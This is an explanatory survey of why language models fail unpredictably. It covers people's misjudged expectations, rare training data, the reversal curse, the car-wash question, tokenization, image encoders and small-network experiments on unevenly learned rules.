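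People's reactions were fairly predictable. The best predictor, an older and fairly small language model called BERT, identified which of two pairs had changed people's estimates about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first answer was correct. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimate for another randomly chosen question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer. People trust a model less on harder questions after it fails at something easy, but a correct answer to an easy question does little to raise their trust.

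Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the answers of eight models. They used BERT's estimates of what people would believe and varied the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who demands 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

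The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The first and last models' scores differ by only 0.013, in a test of 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions that a model got wrong, and the results imply that people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The scoring also adjusts for the number of errors, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer of them. The results do show that people were poor at anticipating the failures of all eight models. All eight are now old, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they get to know the technology.

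Some wrong expectations come from comparing a model with people, but others come from inconsistency in the model itself. Users who assume that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do simpler calculus are relying on the order in which people learn mathematics. But in one of the survey's examples, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in and then failed on an almost identical question. Anyone would expect the same result on both, so the inconsistency is in the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes errors of this kind as local and opaque, which makes average accuracy a poor guide to whether the next answer will be correct.

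### The experiment with consultants

The best-known evidence that people misjudge a model's limits comes from the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

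About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a scale from 1 to 10, graders gave average scores of 4.38 to the answers of consultants without AI, 5.68 to those of consultants with GPT-4 alone, and 5.86 to those of consultants who also received the introduction.

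The other 373 consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but crucial details were in interviews with company insiders. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the material. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts.

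The introduction may therefore have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Graders who did not know the right answer also rated recommendations from consultants with AI as more coherent, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager would have had trouble spotting the mistakes from the quality of the writing.

The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a model is misleading them in their own field, even when they were free to ignore its answer. It doesn't show how common such tasks are, because it included only one, which the researchers had built and tested to make GPT-4 fail. The researchers also scored the consultants' answers, not the model's, so the 14- to 25-point drop reflects both GPT-4's weakness and the consultants' willingness to rely on it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that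 a new model can bring a task inside the frontier.

The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and, according to Harvard Business School (2026), came out in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. The journal version includes what Dell'Acqua and colleagues call a full replication, in which shoe-design experts regraded the original answers to the 18 tasks. Their grades showed a slightly larger benefit from AI than the first graders' did. The regrading makes it less likely that polished writing fooled the first graders, but it involved no new consultants and did not cover the brand case.

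Other experiments that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite also show that AI can both help and harm, but who benefits varies. In customer support, the gains went mainly to less skilled workers. On law school exams, the weakest students improved greatly while the strongest did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped high performers and hurt low performers.

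## Do models fail where training data is thin?

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to where models fail, so researchers have looked for a better one in the training data. People write a great deal about a few subjects and very little about most others, which leaves a long tail of facts and tasks that each appear only a few times in the data. If models learn from repetition, they should do worst on the long tail. Testing this requires a model whose training data is public, and the leading companies keep theirs secret, so most of the evidence comes from small or old models.

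### Counting what the training data contains

Arithmetic is a good test because someone who knows how to multiply finds 23 about as easy as 24. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appears in the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. They tested GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile and has 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In each question, they asked it to multiply or add a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50.

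With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition, where it got 88.2% right, the gap was 16.8 points. It was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

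Part of the gap may exist because numbers such as 1, 2 and 10, which are presumably among the most common, are also the easiest to multiply by. The gap also disappeared when the rule was simple enough. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J got every conversion right with 16 examples. With the same number of examples, it got 56.7% of conversions from years to months right, and its accuracy was 58.7 percentage points higher on common cases than on rare ones.

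*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study of facts. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. These counts are rough, because a document can mention both without answering the question. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% answered the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

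The number of relevant documents still predicted accuracy well. The largest model in the study, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Image models show the same pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of objects, from 27 tests and counted the training examples in which both the picture and its caption contained each concept. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

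performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points each time the number of training examples of a concept grows tenfold. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, but the next 10 points require 10,000 examples, and the 10 after that require 100,000. Few concepts have that many examples, and more than two thirds of the concepts studied were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets.

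Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, although the gap narrowed among the larger models. Some of the drop could be because the concepts are hard to tell apart, since many small brown snakes look alike. The main results for the image generators were based on ratings of how attractive the pictures were, not whether they showed the right thing, but measures of how well the pictures matched the request gave similar trends.

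The researchers tested whether accuracy was higher for common concepts simply because more of their training pictures closely resembled the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but its relationship with frequency remained. The relationship also held for models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions.

### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

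Rarity can also affect tasks that require no knowledge of facts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that to anticipate a model's weaknesses, we should consider the problem it was trained to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even on tasks with a fixed rule, where probability should make no difference.

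One task McCoy and colleagues used was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Other shifts are no harder but much rarer. They also varied the messages. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to get even less probable sentences.

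GPT-4's accuracy differed in all the ways they predicted.

| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or rare version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a 13-place shift | 51% | 13% |
| The correct answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with a 13-place shift | 21% | 11% |

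GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so trouble with spelling doesn't explain these results. When it decoded a message incorrectly, the output was often still a fluent sentence. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a 12-place shift, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

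P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second is how common that answer is in text generally. In a cipher only one message fits, so a perfect decoder gives every other message a fit of zero, and the second factor doesn't matter. An imperfect decoder gives wrong messages some fit too, so the second factor can change the result. Suppose the right message fits 20 times better than a wrong one. If both are equally common, the right one gets about 95% of the probability. If the wrong one is 100 times more common, the right one gets only about 17%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it carried out this calculation.

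Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

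The rarity of the task mattered much less for o1. GPT-4 was far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9% respectively. But o1 generated far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. The gap in accuracy returned on harder material. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. More computation can apparently make up for thin training data, up to a point.

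These models are now several generations old, but the 13 families in Humanity's First Exam that require a model to suppress its natural output may test something similar. In both cases, the correct answer is unlikely in ordinary text.

### A lower limit on factual errors

Some facts don't appear in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so if one is missing from the training data, a model can only guess or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will get such facts wrong.

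The limit depends on how many facts are missing from the training data, and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a collection of statements each gives one person's birthday, and we draw them one at a time in random order until none are left. The last statement is about somebody new only if that person appears nowhere else in the collection. Since every statement is equally likely to come last, the chance of this equals the share of statements about people who appear once. The chance that another statement from the same source would be about somebody new is almost the same.

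Suppose the training data contains a million birthday statements, of which 200,000 are about people mentioned only once and 800,000 are about 50,000 better-known people. About 20% of new questions from the same source will be about people who aren't in the data, because the estimate depends on the share of statements about people mentioned once (20%), not on their share of all the people (80%). A random guess is right once in 365 times, so a model that correctly reproduces every birthday in its training data and guesses the rest will be wrong about 19.9% of the time.

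A model that retains everything in its training data gets all the once-mentioned birthdays right. The number of these birthdays matters only as a rough estimate of how much is missing from the data. A real model also fails to retain some of its training data, as BLOOM's low accuracy on questions with ten relevant training documents suggests, so its error rate will usually be higher.

The formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

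error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements about facts that appear only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, as in the example, and δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% with a million training statements and 18% with 100 million.

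The proof assumes that every fact is arbitrary, that there is one way to state it, that the training data contains no mistakes, and that the questions come from the same source as the data. Mistakes in the data would probably raise a model's error rate, while patterns in the facts would lower it by letting the model make educated guesses. For example, a person's name is a better clue to their native language than to their birthday.

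The limit also requires the model to be well calibrated, which here means that the answers it assigns high probability make up the same share of its own output as of real text. Pretraining encourages this, but later training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The limit therefore applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained.

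An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one form of the earlier limit is meaningless when the training data is large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

A model can bring its error rate down to zero by declining to answer. In the birthday example, a model that says "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't seen would answer 80% of questions correctly, decline the other 20%, and get none wrong. The theorem allows this because the model would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes δ about 0.2 and cancels the limit.

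Most benchmarks don't reward a model for declining to answer. Nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and declines the rest gets 80%, while one that guesses the rest and is almost always wrong gets 80.05%. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the model that declines would still get 80%, but the one that guesses would get 60.1%.

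### Tokens missing from the training data

One kind of gap in the training data is visible inside the model. Before training, developers create a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and they often build it from different text than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can therefore be almost absent from the training data, which leaves the model with a token it has barely learned to use. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", and others are fragments of usernames or computer code. Putting one of these tokens in a prompt can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

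Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect tokens that rarely or never appeared in training, without seeing the training data. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and training normally updates a token's input vector only when the token appears. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step. If a token never appears, its vector keeps shrinking towards zero, so a very short vector suggests that the token was rare or absent in training. This signal isn't reliable in models that use the same vectors for input and output, so for those Land and Bartolo look for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

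Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The warning signs closely tracked how often each token appeared in training. They then prompted OLMo to repeat each of 49,575 tokens and counted a failure if it never gave the token a probability of at least 1%. The 2% of tokens with the strongest warning signs included 175 of the 191 failures, whereas a random 2% would have included about four.

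Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they examined, typically making up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. A major cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while GPT-NeoX uses one built from the Pile. Among the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 failures in GPT-J and 10 in GPT-NeoX.

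They also tried tokens from shared tokenizers on models whose weights are secret. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o's new tokenizer has its own under-trained tokens. Developers can find and remove these tokens before releasing a model, so the failures they cause are unusually predictable. However, the method checks only single tokens, so it can miss a rare fact or task that is expressed entirely in common ones.

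### Is rarity the cause?

Models did worse on rare questions because they lacked the information, not because the questions were harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by measuring how well people answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Language models also did better on these questions than on common ones once the researchers gave them the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

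For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model, then retrained it without any of the relevant documents they had found for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers. But the researchers removed all of a question's documents at once, so the experiment can't show how much more 100 documents help than ten.

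Later experiments suggest that the number of documents is only part of the explanation. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to particular facts. This consistently affected what models learned, but adding documents did not guarantee that a model would learn a fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Some facts may have survived because the search missed some relevant documents, or because the facts were still available in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that removes facts from a model's Persian training text to isolate what it can carry over from English.

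What a model learns about a pattern also depends on what else is in its training data. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) looked at verbs that can go with two sentence patterns, as in "she gave the book to him" and "she gave him the book". For ten verbs, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on text in which the more conventional pattern was three times as frequent. In a separate run, they tripled the less conventional one instead. The first change had about two and a half times the effect of the second. If only frequency mattered, the effects should have been equal and opposite. GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards, and grammar may differ from facts in this respect.

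Researchers can also start from a model's answer and trace it back to the training documents that made it more likely. This is easiest when the failure is distinctive. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model with an open tokenizer corpus, to single files. One of these files was a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

Tracing reasoning back to training data is harder, because the useful documents may not mention the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models learn to reason from text that demonstrates procedures. If that is right, counts like those of Razeghi and colleagues leave out much of the relevant data, because a model could get better at multiplying by 23 from worked examples that use other numbers.

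Nobody outside the companies can make these counts for the latest models. For facts, public data may be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections and got nearly the same order each time, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But public text reveals little about the tasks that companies add in later training. Questions about the third letter of each word on a neon sign, for example, are probably rare in Astra's training data, but that is a guess.

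Models make some mistakes on easy tasks that have little to do with thin data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. A model receives the word as a few tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference comes from how each model used that data.

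## Why do models fail on things their training data covers?

A model can get a question wrong even when its training data contains everything needed to answer it. Experiments point to at least four causes. The model may store a fact in a form that it can retrieve for some questions but not others. It may give a conspicuous detail more weight than the point of the question. It may lose letters or visual details before it starts to reason. And it may learn a rule only well enough to handle common cases.

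### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model may not be able to. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, using 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then gave the largest GPT-3 model a description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7% of the time for the 30 facts whose description had always come before the name in training, but never for the 30 facts whose name had always come first. For those, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

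Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts from training isn't one of logic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the difference to the direction of pretraining. A sentence that gives Hawthorne's name before the title trains a model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. The training method matters. On one reversal test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%.

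Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked to name the child of each parent in those pairs, it succeeded on only 33%, even with ten attempts at each. The gap is wider than 79 to 33, because GPT-4 had already answered all of these pairs correctly in the other direction. But GPT-4's training data is secret, and its later training may have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals.

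The gap between answering questions in the original direction and in reverse is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it. On stored facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

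Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But the models may instead have used the forward direction to check each option. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk club and one option is Oasis, a model can recall where Oasis first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

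The same study suggests that models store many rare facts that they have trouble recalling. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly, including two reversed ones.

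### Repairing the reversal curse

One repair for the reversal curse is to train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names kept intact, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied why two other repairs work. Both repairs hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. They succeeded only if the model sometimes had to restore the name that the reverse question asks for. Otherwise, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where the researchers could test this.

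Even the repaired models seemed to treat a fact and its reverse as two different facts. Their internal representations of the two were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent mapping from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models had stored the reverse as a second entry. If so, the repair has to cover each fact separately.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute that models need to see the reversed facts. They add statements to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A simplified version of their argument uses one couple and a table of scores that link the person in the question to the person in the answer.

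| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | a | 1 |
| Question about Bob | x | b |

Learning that Alice's husband is Bob sets the top right score to 1. Many tables fit that fact, and training the paper's one-layer model tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of how complex a table is. When a and b are zero, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero, so the model learns no link from Bob back to Alice. The extra statements also set a and b to 1. For x up to 1, the norm is then √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x is 1, so the model learns the reverse link without being trained on it directly.

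When Ma and colleagues tested this method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 made-up couples, accuracy on reverse questions rose from around zero to nearly 50%. It was close to 100% when every name was a single token and 10% when names had three tokens. The model also learned a shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The version that worked makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to be trained to produce the name.

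### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should they walk or drive? It is much like the repair-shop question that Weeraman put to several chatbots. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

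No model needs rare knowledge to see that the car has to be there. To find out what determines the answer, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in seven openly available models. At each distance d they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favors walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood the car-wash question would favor driving at every distance, so its curve would be flat and below zero.

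Each of the seven curves fell with distance in nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve, by 2.0 to 10.1. For six of the models, this was too little to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, said to drive, but its curve had the same shape. It got the question right because it leans towards driving in general. Even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, it only weakly prefers walking, with an s of 0.9, or about a 71% chance of "walk". Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 from s lowers that chance to about 17%.

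Li and colleagues also compared the influence of the distance and the goal by replacing each in turn. When the replacement contradicted the original, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal. With neutral replacements, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. Because the ratio is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model relies on each, they base their argument on the distance curves.

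A model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account, so one test uses 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the best answer. For example, changing a couch to a lamp removes a hidden constraint, that a couch is too heavy to carry. Selectivity is how much more often a model picks the option that respects the constraint when there is one than when there isn't.

| | Constraint present | Constraint absent | Selectivity |
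|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if you test only questions with a constraint, but it often applies constraints that aren't there. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Across the ten models tested, the hardest constraints were those like the car wash, where an object has to be present. Models respected these 73% of the time, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

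### Noticing the problem and acting on it

A model may also point out a problem with a request and then ignore it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or calculation based on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and went along with the request anyway. The researchers kept questions that had already made a model fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

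Wu and colleagues report that models often showed the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the original task and its numbers. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. However, they checked this on answers in which the model had already recognized the trap, so the result is weaker evidence about answers in which the model missed it.

Getting a model to write down its goal can help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a template that makes the model state the task before it answers the car-wash question. In one set of 20 trials, all 17 correct answers came after the model had described the task as getting the car there. In the other three trials, the stated task was about the person. The template worked much less often inside longer prompts. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it worked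 in all 100 trials on its own, but in none of 20 trials with one longer prompt and six of 20 with another.

These tests also don't show whether the template makes a model think about the car or just makes it more cautious. Li and colleagues tried three other prompts on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04.

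### Letters hidden inside tokens

Sometimes the information a question depends on is hard to get from what the model receives, as with the letters in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives only an ID number for each token. If a tokenizer splits "raspberry" into tokens 4127 and 880, neither number shows how many Rs the word has. The split also differs between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in early versions of Llama.

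A model can still learn a token's spelling from other text, and GPT-4 spelled nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' test words correctly. So tokens make letters harder to use without removing them completely, and they may not be the main reason that models miscount letters. In *CharBench* (2025), counting accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer had split the word, which suggests that models have difficulty with counting itself.

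Tokenization can cause errors even in tasks that don't involve spelling, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Say Anything but This* (2026) tested this by asking models to replace certain words and leave the rest unchanged. It attributes some of their failures to not recognizing that different token sequences represent the same text.

### Details lost from images

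A model that accepts pictures usually has an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. According to *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), early models of this kind used encoders from CLIP, which learn to match whole pictures with whole descriptions. The caption "a cat on a sofa" fits a picture whichever way the cat's tail curls, so this training does little to make the encoder keep that detail. *VIVAS* (2026) argues that the next stage of training can make the loss of detail worse, because a model that learns only from producing text tends to discard visual details the text doesn't need.

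More reasoning can't restore a detail that is gone. *MIRL* (2026) expresses this with an inequality from information theory, for a model that first describes an image and then reasons about it:

I(answer; image | question) ≤ I(description; image | question)

The left side is how much the answer can reveal about the image, given the question, and the right side is how much the description reveals. If the description leaves out a detail, the model can only guess it. This strictly holds only when the model reasons from the description alone. Many models can go back to the image vectors while they reason, but that won't help if the encoder dropped the detail.

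In other cases the encoder keeps information that the model doesn't use. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 examples in which changing the image had almost no effect on a model's answer. Linear probes on the encoders' output could distinguish altered images from originals 72 to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The encoders' output therefore contained some information about the change, though not necessarily the detail needed to answer the question. Information can also fade inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about object outlines builds up through the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

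The visual errors that dominate Humanity's First Exam could therefore come from a poor encoder or from a language model that uses a good encoder's output poorly. A better encoder would not help in the second case.

### Rules learned only as far as needed

Large models are hard to study because nobody knows exactly which rules they have learned. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) instead uses small networks and a game with known rules. Each round, the network sees a board on which four weights lie in five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A total of up to 12 units makes the board low, 13 to 23 makes it neutral, and 24 or more makes it high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. The correct probabilities, in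 that order, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with the switch off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 with it on.

On ordinary sequences, the networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that ignored earlier boards. Tsiokos then constructed sequences with one low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones, so that the network had to remember the switch's position. He measured error here as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities, and the largest error was about 0.25 in each of three networks. The correct probabilities for the two switch positions are exactly 0.25 apart by this measure, so the worst predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the opposite position. Eight neutral boards in a row come up about once in 65,536 tries, so mistakes on such sequences barely affect the average.

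The networks also learned the addition unevenly. Before training, a linear probe could read the totals of slots 2 to 5 from a network's internal values on 24–37% of boards. After training, this fell to 5–10%, while for slot 1, the only one that matters, it rose to 97–98%. Even slot 1 was unreliable near the cutoffs. Three later networks together misread 473 of the boards Tsiokos tested, and in 433 of these the total was within about two units of a cutoff.

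Supplying the exact totals nearly eliminated the misreadings, although one of three networks still failed another test. In a separate experiment, Tsiokos took a network that added perfectly and trained it further, rewarding only good predictions and doing nothing to preserve exact addition. After one update, the network got at most 13 of 128 boards completely right.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each training example lists the starting board, then the moves, and then a full stop. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same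 way on a board that was already solved. The model had assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Yet every solution in the training data passes through these easy positions at the end. The model had produced the final move correctly thousands of times, but only at the end of a long sequence, without ever being given a nearly solved board as the starting position. As with the reversal curse, it couldn't use what it had learned when the problem was presented in a different form.

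Neither experiment shows what happens in large models. Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 parameters, and he leaves tests of larger systems to future work. Bhatia's model was trained only on puzzle solutions, whereas a large model learns from far more varied data and can often check its work by reasoning.

### Finding the cause of one failure

To find out why a model fails on a particular question, you can change one thing at a time and see which change fixes the failure. You first repeat the original question, perhaps 20 times, to check that the failure is consistent, then run each altered version about as many times.

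| Change to the question | Likely cause if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Spell out the letters, or describe the relevant part of the picture | The model wasn't getting or using that information |
| Ask for the same fact in the opposite direction | The model stored the fact in one direction |
| Remove the distracting detail and keep the goal | The detail outweighed the goal |
| Use a more typical case of the same rule | The model learned the rule only for usual cases |

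*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) applies a similar method to whole benchmarks. It gives a model better visual information, leaves the reasoning to the model, and counts how many failures disappear. It then combines the model's own visual information with stronger reasoning. Some failures disappear only when both the visual information and the reasoning are improved.

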